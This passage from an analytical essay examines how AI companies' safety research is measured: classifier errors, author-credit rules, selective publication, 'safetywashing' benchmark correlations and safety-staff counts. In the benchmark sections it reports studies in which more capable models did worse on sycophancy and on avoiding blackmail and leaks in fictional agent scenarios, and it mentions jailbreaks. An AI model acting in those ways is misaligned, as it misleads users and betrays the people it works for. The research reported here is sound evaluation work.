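IBM has the highest share here. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, ranks eighth among companies by number of safety papers, with 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in ETO's top ten. One likely reason is that a broad definition favours companies that have long worked on making narrow systems reliable, such as those that sell software to banks or parts for cars. Another is that ETO draws partly on OpenAlex, where Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers.

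### How classifier errors inflate a rare category

Reading tens of thousands of papers would take too long, so most of these studies use a classifier, a program that flags papers that appear to be about safety. Its precision is the fraction of flagged papers that are actually about safety. Its recall is the fraction of all safety papers that it flags.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, its classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent against labels from ETO's own staff. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the papers and agreed with the staff labels only 75 percent of the time, so no classifier could have matched both sets.

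An analyst who knows both rates can correct a count:

real safety papers = papers flagged × precision ÷ recall

For Google, this gives 363 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 333 papers. The correction is small because the false positives and the missed papers nearly cancel out.

Precision depends on how common safety papers are in the set being searched. Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of safety papers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The table shows its precision on a test sample in which safety papers are common and on AI research in general, where they are rare.

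| | Test sample | AI research in general |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real safety papers | 3,000 | 300 |
| Safety papers found (80%) | 2,400 | 240 |
| Other papers wrongly flagged (2%) | 140 | 194 |
| **Total flagged** | **2,540** | **434** |
| Precision | 94% | 55% |

The classifier performs equally well in both columns. But general AI research contains so many papers on other subjects that a 2 percent error rate on them produces almost as many false positives as correctly identified safety papers. The analyst reports 434 safety papers when there are 300, an overestimate of 45 percent, even though the classifier's precision in the test was 94 percent.

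ETO tested its classifier on papers it had gathered because they might be about safety, so the test sample resembles the one in the first column. ETO's published scores imply that roughly 30 percent of the test papers were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the rest. The classifier can't be wrongly flagging papers at that rate across all AI research, because it flags only about 3 percent of papers in total. The test papers were probably harder to sort than typical AI papers, many of which are obviously about something else. The test doesn't measure the classifier's precision in everyday use. If that precision were 50 percent, Google's corrected total would be about 227 papers instead of 333.

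False positives also inflate the safety count of a company that publishes more capability research. Suppose two companies each publish 20 safety papers, but one publishes 100 papers overall and the other 1,000. The classifier in the table would count about 18 safety papers for the first company, 16 of them real and 2 false. It would count about 36 for the second, because 2 percent of its 980 other papers adds roughly 20 false positives. The second company would appear to do twice as much safety research, and publishing more papers on topics such as faster chips would widen the gap.

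Analysts can remove many of these errors with a second, closer check. Silva and Oduro first had a language model keep any paper that might be about safety, which gave 3,172 candidates. A related model then judged how central safety was to each one, which cut the total by 31 percent to 2,182. When they repeated the second step on a sample with a model from a different family, the two models agreed on 85 percent of papers. Most candidates passed this step, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was only 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers read the abstracts of the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29.

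A classifier also needs enough text, and Finke's model used only titles. A model could easily misclassify "Putting up Bumpers", a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, as something other than safety if it had only the title.

### Which company gets the credit

Papers often have authors from several institutions, and counting methods differ in how they credit each institution. For example, a paper might have ten authors, three of them at Google DeepMind, with a university student as first author. ETO's Research Almanac credits an institution with a whole paper if at least one author works there, according to its *Documentation*, so DeepMind would get 1. Strauss and colleagues use fractional counting, which credits an institution with only its share of a paper's authors, so DeepMind would get 0.3. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if its first author worked at the company or the company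 published it on its website, so DeepMind would get 0 unless it had posted the paper itself.

The conference tracker's creators counted papers in two ways and got very different totals. When they credited each paper only to the organisation that appeared to have led it, Google DeepMind had 42 safety papers, behind MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46. When they counted any affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The creators were more lenient with Mila than with companies, and sometimes named it as the lead when its members had only co-written or mentored a paper. They estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations.

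The counting method also changes how companies compare with universities. With whole counting, the universities in Strauss and colleagues' study had 2.1 times as many safety papers as the companies (795 to 383). With fractional counting, the ratio falls to 1.7 (438 to 255) because the universities co-wrote more of their papers with outsiders.

Fractional counting is probably the best of these methods for estimating effort. A company that supplies three of a paper's ten authors has done roughly three tenths of the work, whereas one that supplies a single adviser to a university paper may have contributed only a few afternoons. But fractional counting treats every author's contribution as equal, and it gives no credit to a company that paid for the chips but supplied no authors. It also needs a rule for people with two employers. Strauss and colleagues assigned each person to one institution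 and gave priority to the institutions they were studying, so a researcher who worked for both Google and a university outside the study would have counted entirely for Google.

Better data on authors' affiliations can reorder a ranking even if the method stays the same. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, Google was among the world's three biggest producers of safety papers. In ETO's current figures, for 2019 to 2024, it is seventh, behind Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and four others. Five of the six years are the same, so a real fall in Google's output is unlikely to be the main reason. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new figures use more accurate affiliation data, which probably explains most of the change. A journalist comparing the two rankings could easily conclude that Google was retreating from safety research.

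### How much each paper should count

Counting every paper equally ignores how much work each one took. Two people might spend three months on a theoretical paper, using half a researcher-year and almost no compute. Twenty people might spend a year training and testing a large model, using 20 researcher-years and possibly millions of dollars' worth of chips. If all the authors work at the same company, both whole and fractional counting give it one paper in each case, although the second project took 40 times as much labour.

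Costs vary by topic too. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models, which is one reason the topic suits universities. Recruiting human participants for a study also takes money and time, and only about 1 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data include such a study. If a company moved its staff from small interpretability projects to a few big experiments on its best model, its paper count would probably fall while its safety investment rose.

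An analyst could count authors instead of papers. The theoretical paper would then count as 2 and the large experiment as 20, which is closer to the real ratio of investment but still leaves out how long each person worked and how many chips they used. Author lists also include people who contributed very little, and a company could lengthen them without spending more.

Weighting papers by citations is a common alternative. It makes companies look far more productive. In Strauss and colleagues' full set of generative AI papers, with fractional counting, the five companies account for 30 percent of the papers but 60 percent of the citations:

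| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

For safety and reliability papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. Only Google DeepMind also has more papers than each of the universities.

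These citation figures don't measure investment. A paper from OpenAI may attract citations because millions of people use the product it describes, and another thousand citations cost the company nothing extra. As with the CT scanner patents, plain counts probably follow spending more closely than citation-weighted ones, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI safety papers.

Citation totals also depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's citation total by 73 percent but would hardly change a plain count of papers, where it would be one of 65.

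Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so raw citation totals also make a company's recent work look weak. ETO avoids this by comparing each paper with others from the same year and counting those in the most cited tenth. On that measure, Google rises from seventh to third in the world for safety research, with 119 highly cited papers, and Carnegie Mellon drops from first to second.

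### Safety's share of AI research

ETO's earlier analysis put safety at about 2 percent of all AI research. ETO does not give a worldwide total for 2019 to 2024, but its country figures allow an estimate. American institutions contributed to 11,829 safety papers, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety papers worldwide. The same calculation for all AI research gives a little over 1.8 million papers, so safety's share was about 3 percent.

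| Count | What it covers | Definition of safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research, 2019–2024 | Broad, includes bias and robustness | about 3% |
| Conference tracker | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow, leaves out fairness and general reliability | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow, leaves out bias and privacy | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences with workshops, 2020–2025 | Keywords checked by a language model | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
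| Strauss and colleagues, companies | Generative AI papers from five companies, 2020–March 2025 | Broad, includes bias, privacy and policy | 15% |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities | Generative AI papers from six universities, 2020–March 2025 | Broad, includes bias, privacy and policy | 12% |

The tracker's 8.3 percent for 2026 is much higher than ETO's 3 percent mostly because the figures cover different years. Between 2019 and 2024, the years that ETO covers, the tracker found 585 safety papers among 31,566 at top conferences, or 1.9 percent. That is lower than ETO's share for AI research as a whole, probably because the tracker defines safety much more narrowly.

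Silva and Oduro found that Roytburg and Miller use the broader definition of safety, yet their share is about the same. Dates also explain this, because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, and 2025 was the year with the most safety papers. Their total also includes workshops and demonstrations, which may have a different share of safety work.

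Strauss and colleagues found much higher shares partly because they looked only at generative AI, where safety research has grown fastest, and only at leading institutions. Their definition also covers problems that appear after a product's release. They first searched for keywords as general as "testing", "control" and "evaluation", which alone would have classed about half of all the papers as safety research, and then used a language model to cut the number to 1,178.

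Companies may publish safety research more readily than capability research, so safety's share of a company's papers may be higher than its share of the company's effort. The difference between 15 percent for companies and 12 percent for universities is therefore weak evidence that companies care more about safety.

The counts agree most closely on growth. In the conference tracker, safety rose from 1.5 percent of papers in 2023 to 4.2 percent in 2024 and 6.1 percent in 2025. Silva and Oduro, who covered seven more conferences, found 1.5, 4.0 and 6.4 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence because the studies share three conferences and both used DeepSeek models with very similar categories. But a shared error seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since it would have to grow fourfold in two years.

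Most of that growth came from outside the AI companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the tracker had a link to a safety organisation, AI company or funder that it covers. In 2026 the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the tracker's creators could obtain, or 16 percent. The doubling of safety's share between 2024 and 2026 therefore doesn't show that AI companies doubled their safety research, because it mostly reflects work by people they don't employ.

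## What companies withhold and what they relabel as safety

An AI company that publishes half of its safety research and almost none of its capability research will look much more devoted to safety than it is. Counting papers more carefully can't correct this, because the unpublished research isn't in any database.

### How secrecy changes the safety share

Let s be safety's true share of a company's finished research, d the disclosure rate for safety work, and c the disclosure rate for capability work. Then:

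published share = sd / (sd + (1 − s)c)

Suppose a company finishes 1,000 pieces of research, 60 on safety and 940 on capability, so safety's share of the research, s, is 6 percent. It publishes 50 percent of the safety work and 5 percent of the capability work. Outsiders see 30 safety papers and 47 capability papers, so safety's share of the published work is 39 percent.

If the company then worries about competitors and publishes only 2 percent of its capability work, outsiders see the same 30 safety papers but only 19 capability papers. Safety's share of published papers rises to 61 percent, even though the company does no more safety research than before. If the company had instead doubled safety's share of its work to 12 percent and kept the same publication rules, safety's share of published papers would have risen to only 58 percent.

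The 6 percent is Anthropic's figure for compute, and safety's share of its finished research is probably higher. The disclosure rates are invented, because companies don't seem to publish their real ones. With a true share of 6 percent, other rates give these results:

| Safety work published | Capability work published | Safety share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 14% |
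| 50% | 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% |

The values of d and c affect the published share only through the ratio of d to c, so an analyst who can guess that ratio can estimate the true share from the published one. Strauss and colleagues found that about 15 percent of generative AI papers from five companies were on safety and reliability. If those companies are equally likely to publish safety work and other work, the true share is also 15 percent. If they are three times as likely to publish safety work, the true share is about 6 percent, and if they are ten times as likely, it is under 2 percent.

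The formula assumes that all research is about either safety or capability, which isn't true of Google DeepMind. Suppose the company in the example also finished 100 pieces of pure science and published 80 of them. Safety's share of published work would fall from 39 to 19 percent, while its true share would hardly change.

### What companies keep back

Finke compared publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but one reader objected that public data could not show how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety. Finke had expected companies to publish successful capability results after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely share them at all, though many are still good about publishing safety work.

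That is one person's impression, but press reports about Google DeepMind are consistent with it. In April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

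These rules probably lowered both disclosure rates. Scientists found it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques, which reduces c, and harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in the company's products, which includes a lot of safety research. The published safety share could therefore have risen or fallen.

An embargo on capability papers also temporarily raises safety's share of a company's publications. If a company that normally publishes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year starts delaying every capability paper by six months in January, it will publish only 40 of them that year, and safety's share will rise from 20 to 33 percent. The next year the share will fall back to 20 percent, which an analyst could mistake for a retreat from safety.

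Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration in Google DeepMind's London offices over legally binding restrictions on what employees can say. Finke also mentioned safety researchers at the company who had trouble getting permission to publish.

At OpenAI, the reported disputes are mostly about economic and social research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, Cunningham described pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In 2026 the New York Times reported that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, had stopped or sidelined several studies. As Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises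 the report, they covered:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap among ChatGPT users
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT influences career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

The claim is based on anonymous sources. Lehane did not deny that OpenAI had given some research lower priority, and said the company wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics."

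Few of the paper counts would include any of these topics under safety, so the reports are only indirect evidence about d. But they suggest that OpenAI has sometimes held back findings that might embarrass it, and evidence that a model harms its users would be at least as embarrassing as evidence of a gender gap.

Companies can also limit what others publish about them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. If an evaluator's findings stay private, the safety work behind them is missing from the public record, even though the company may have used staff time and compute to support it.

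Low disclosure seems to be common among AI start-ups. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, looked for papers from 317 private AI companies that had been worth over a billion dollars, counting only those whose first or corresponding author worked at the company. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article by the Chinese science journalist 许 (2026). Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had five or more such papers. The real disclosure rate is higher than these figures suggest, because many of those employees don't do research and the study ignored blog posts and technical reports. The study also doesn't separate safety from capability, so we can't use it to estimate the ratio of d to c.

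### Why safety research stays private

Some safety research is dangerous to publish. A paper on how a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) may help attackers write better ones. Delaney and colleagues consider this a good reason to keep some robustness research private, but they see few problems with publishing interpretability research. They also mention national security, since foreign governments can read the papers too.

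Safety research can also be commercially valuable. If a training method makes a model both safer and more useful, publishing it helps competitors. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but AI companies usually gain little from disclosure, according to Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and described it in a 2017 paper. It patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it, according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta.

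Publishing also carries legal risk, because people could use a company's evidence of harm from its product to sue it. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons to avoid researching or publicising problems that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Only 4 percent of the company papers they studied covered high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, or business liabilities such as copyright. The companies may have done little research on these subjects, or done it and kept it private. Secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation, because universities don't face the same legal risk and only 6 percent of their papers covered these subjects.

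A lot of work also stays private for dull reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, and an engineer who has fixed a safety problem may prefer to start on the next one. This probably affects routine safety work the most, because a better content filter may protect millions of people from harm without being novel enough for a conference.

### Why companies publish anyway

Publishing gives away knowledge that a company paid for, but economists usually say it helps the company with recruiting, reputation and influence over regulation.

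Researchers want to be known outside their company, so an employer that lets them publish should find it easier to hire them. Google DeepMind's hiring is a rough test of this. Its share of research and engineering hires by major AI labs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. The founder of Zeki Data, the firm that produced these figures, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But current and former staff also blamed better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, which isn't an obvious choice for someone who wants to publish capability research. The rules may have deterred some recruits, but they're unlikely to explain most of the fall.

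Companies can attract recruits by publishing either safety or capability research. Delaney and colleagues expect a good safety reputation to help a company attract both staff and customers. A capability paper may impress the same people, but competitors can also use it to catch up. A company that cares about its image and its lead will therefore tend to publish safety work more readily, which raises d relative to c.

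A company that wants to influence regulation also has reason to publish safety research, though perhaps only certain kinds. Saunders argues that policymakers give more access to a company with a tidy proposal than to one with an ambiguous finding. If so, companies will publish solutions more readily than problems. For example, a company would be more likely to publish a paper on a new safeguard than one showing that the old safeguard failed, even if both took the same effort.

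Companies seem to differ in how they handle unfavorable findings. Saunders contrasts OpenAI, which is reportedly cautious, with Anthropic, which published research on users who regretted letting its model make personal decisions for them. Anthropic also published experiments in which junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their own work less well. Saunders thinks Anthropic publishes bad results partly to build its brand. Whatever the motive, publishing them would give Anthropic more papers than a company that did as much research but kept such findings private.

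### Capability work with a safety label

A company can also raise its published safety share by calling capability research safety research. In the first example, outsiders saw 30 safety papers and 47 capability papers. If five of the 47 were relabelled as safety, the share would rise from 39 to 45 percent. The effect is larger at an open company. If the company published half of its work, outsiders would see 30 safety papers and 470 capability papers, and relabelling a tenth of the 470 would raise the share from 6 to 15 percent.

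Relabeling can inflate counts of safety papers because most counts classify papers by title and abstract, which the company writes. Adding two sentences about safety to an abstract may change how a language model classifies the whole paper.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the problem, uses the word for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. It describes three ways this happens: people tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, companies report flattering safety scores for publicity, and researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants.

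The study did not count relabelled papers. It tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to measure safety, really measure something different from general capability. The method had three steps:

1. Collect the scores of dozens of language models on capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.
2. Combine each model's scores into one capability score, using the single weighted combination that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component). For the 26 chat models, it captured about 71 percent of the variation.
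3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. They considered correlations below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. These are some of the results for chat models:

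| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI on hard tasks | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
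| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability, so a company could improve them just by training a bigger model. On others, such as those for sycophancy, more capable models did worse.

Ren and colleagues also describe a misuse of BBQ, a test for social bias. BBQ includes a set of questions that its creators added to check reading comprehension. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

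The models in the study are now more than two years old, and the results may not hold for newer ones. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to *Safetywashing*, acknowledged that correlations can change as models improve. TruthfulQA scores, for instance, had been less closely correlated with capability among weaker models. One reader of the post pointed out that correlation ignores the size of the differences. If every model scores between 80 and 81 percent on a test, the ranking may follow capability perfectly, but nobody could advertise the gain as a breakthrough.

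### Later tests of safety benchmarks

Later studies support the main finding for some benchmarks but not for safety benchmarks in general. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to each other, although privacy and unsafe behaviour were negatively related to capability. Accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning ability more closely than it followed other measures of bias. This is a problem because, as Desai and colleagues note, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

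*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. *Safetywashing* had included the same leaderboard, under an earlier name, among its alignment benchmarks. Researchers thus treated it as a safety measure in 2024 and a capability measure in 2025, which rather supports Ren and colleagues' point.

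For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, the relation between capability and safety scores depends heavily on the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across 21 models, the more capable ones completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 and the blackmail and leak correlation weakened to −0.16, though both changes could be due to chance.

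Even the choice of metric can matter. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

A better safety score is weak evidence that a company invested more in safety. On some benchmarks, a bigger model could have produced the same gain, and on others, the gain could have come from flaws in the benchmark's design. A paper that reports progress on TruthfulQA may still describe real safety research, but the score alone can't establish that.

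### Work that makes models both safer and more useful

A company could accept all of this and still object to the word "relabelling", because work that makes a model both safer and more useful is still safety work. A car maker that fits better brakes has invested in safety even if the brakes also help to sell cars, and training on human feedback is similar.

This objection seems right about investment, because safety work still counts as effort when it also has a commercial benefit. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve. That is sensible advice about what to work on next, but it doesn't change how much a company has already spent on safety.

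A high correlation across models also doesn't prove that a particular project did nothing for safety. The Brier score, for example, depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, so comparing two companies' models on it mostly shows which is more accurate. But if researchers improve a single model's score without making it more accurate, they have made its confidence more reliable. To judge whether a paper is real safety research, an analyst can check whether it compares the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often drop this kind of control once a benchmark becomes popular.

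Whether to count work that serves both safety and profit depends on what the reader wants to know. A forecaster estimating how much safety research gets done should include it. A regulator who wants to know whether a company will pay for safety when there is no profit in it should exclude it, since the company would probably have done that work anyway. An analyst should report the total with and without it. Companies face the same choice when they decide how much of their computing power to count as safety.

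### Which comparisons survive

Counts of safety papers are more reliable than safety's share of all papers, because secrecy about capabilities research doesn't affect them. A count still depends on what fraction of its safety work a company publishes, but that fraction cancels out when an analyst compares the same company at two dates, on the same topic, under the same publication rules. If Anthropic published twice as many interpretability papers this year as two years ago and its rules hadn't changed, that would be fairly good evidence that it was doing more of that research. Higher productivity from AI tools could still explain part of the rise.

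A company's paper counts are comparable over time only if the topic stays the same, because some kinds of safety work are much easier to publish than others. Suppose a company publishes 80 percent of its interpretability results and 20 percent of its results on jailbreaks. If it moves half of its interpretability staff to jailbreaks and they stay equally productive, the whole group's output will fall from 80 papers per 100 results to 50, with no change in safety investment.

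Comparisons of Google DeepMind's safety papers, or of its safety share, from before and after the 2025 rules fail this test. An analyst can sometimes detect a change in publication rules from a company's other papers. If the company suddenly publishes fewer capability papers while its safety papers hold steady, new rules are a more likely explanation than a loss of interest in capability.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker, because nobody outside knows how their disclosure rates differ. Comparing companies with universities may be the least reliable, since academics have strong reasons to publish whatever they finish. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety made up 15 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'. If universities publish safety and capability work equally readily, the companies' lead disappears once they are about 1.3 times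 as likely to publish a safety result as a capability result. The real ratio is probably higher, which would mean that safety makes up a smaller share of research at these companies than at the universities.

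## Counting safety staff from job adverts, profiles and departures

A company can hide its research results much more easily than it can hide its researchers, because researchers list their employers online and companies have to advertise for new staff. Staff counts also reflect spending more closely than paper counts do, because they don't depend on how many results each researcher produces or how many the company publishes. Analysts still have to find the safety staff and decide whose work counts as safety.

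Job adverts show which posts a company wants to fill, and profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show who says they work there. Team pages, where they exist, list the people a company chooses to present. An analyst can also collect names from the author lists of safety papers, but this misses everyone whose work stays unpublished, so the count again depends on what the company discloses.

### Measuring AI investment from résumés

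Economists have used such records to estimate how much ordinary American firms invest in AI. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) combined job histories with job adverts. The histories covered about 535 million people worldwide, including roughly 64 percent of the US workforce in 2018. The 180 million American adverts dated from 2007 and 2010 to 2018 and came from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites.

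Their method had four steps:

1. For each of about 15,000 skills, calculate what fraction of the adverts requiring it also mention AI, machine learning, natural language processing or computer vision. TensorFlow, a machine learning tool, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003.
2. Average the scores of all the skills in an advert, and class the advert as an AI job if the average is above 0.1.
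3. Search the résumés for 67 of the highest-scoring skills. A person counts as an AI employee in a given year if one of these terms appears in their job title or description, or in a patent, paper or award from around that time.
4. Divide each firm's AI employees by all its employees.

The share of AI employees at public companies rose from 0.04 percent in 2007 to 0.29 percent in 2018. The method behind these figures avoids a weakness of keyword searches for safety patents, because nobody has to guess in advance which words matter.

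Babina and colleagues' checks on the measure included reading large samples of the jobs it had picked out and comparing the résumé count with the advert count. The two rankings of firms by number of AI jobs had a correlation of 0.32 in 2010 and 0.57 in 2018. Among firms with similar industries, sizes and locations, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.67. An advert count is therefore a fair substitute for a résumé count, but many firms will rank quite differently on the two.

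They also compared changes in each firm's share of AI staff with changes in its R&D spending and found a correlation of 0.27. One therefore accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the other, a weaker result than for patents. R&D budgets cover much more than AI, though, so a fairer test would use spending on AI alone, which firms don't report.

Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020) measured AI adoption from adverts alone, and also found that firms that adopted more AI spent more on R&D and on investment in general. This relation came from adverts for managers with AI skills, while those for IT specialists with AI skills had no robust relation with firm outcomes. If safety hiring is similar, we may not learn much about the safety budget from a few more adverts for specialists.

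An analyst could adapt the method to safety by finding the skills that tend to appear alongside "AI safety". "Interpretability" would probably score highly. "Red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would score lower, because cybersecurity firms use the term too. If a company described its safety mission in every advert, even its accounting jobs would look related to safety, so the analyst would have to remove that text first. It is also unclear how well the method carries over to AI companies, because Babina and colleagues excluded technology firms from their main analysis.

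### What adverts show about AI companies

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles at leading AI companies in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. Denain and Hutcheson didn't count safety roles separately.

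The number of safety adverts is probably small. OpenAI had 21 open chip-design roles, about 3 percent of its total, which implies roughly 700 open roles and about 50 in research. If a fifth of the research roles were in safety, there would be ten safety adverts, too few for small changes to mean much.

Adverts also don't correspond to hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. If a company advertises for a safety researcher for a year without hiring one, an advert count will show continuous investment even though the company has spent almost nothing.

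Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, so an analyst can see how long each advert stays up. When one disappears, the analyst can look for a new profile with a matching title. If none appears after several months, the company may have given up on filling the job.

### Estimates of the number of safety staff

The broadest estimate is a public tally of the whole field from September 2025. Its compiler estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) The compiler listed about 115 organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made an intuitive guess for each one.

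The same compiler had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, but the increase is partly due to better searching. The newer tally includes more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022. The compiler also assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so the tally lists 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the real total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current one, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025.

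For individual companies, the estimates differ much more. The tally gave OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. In 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, said about 200 people worked on safety there, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an update from the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in the months between. Kolter included teams that build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave, and carry out investigations. The tally aimed to count teams working full-time on technical safety research, and its compiler acknowledged it might miss staff who work on safety only some of the time.

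Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated the combined number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. Mentat also notes that the column doesn't define "safety role" and that the average obscures differences between the companies, from about 200 safety staff at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. If the total includes those two figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

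| Estimate | Date | Who it covers | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tally | September 2025 | The whole field | about 1,100 | Team pages, profiles, publications and judgement |
| Public tally, OpenAI only | September 2025 | Technical safety and governance | 25 | Same |
| Olson | March 2026 | Four companies | about 373 | Rough estimate, definition not stated |
| Kolter | 2026 | Safety teams at OpenAI | about 200 | Figure from a board member |

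None of these figures came with an error range. The two for OpenAI differ by a factor of eight, which suggests that honest counts of the same company can be far apart.

### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

Job titles are a poor guide to safety work. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) describes an Anthropic advert for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The job is about how AI systems handle dangerous information, but a search for titles containing "safety" or "alignment" would miss it. Other searches include too many jobs. AI Safety Careers' *Curated AI safety and governance jobs* had 504 active roles, including an Anthropic "Applied AI Architect, Partnerships". That job may be connected with safety, but its title sounds like the sales-related roles that Denain and Hutcheson counted.

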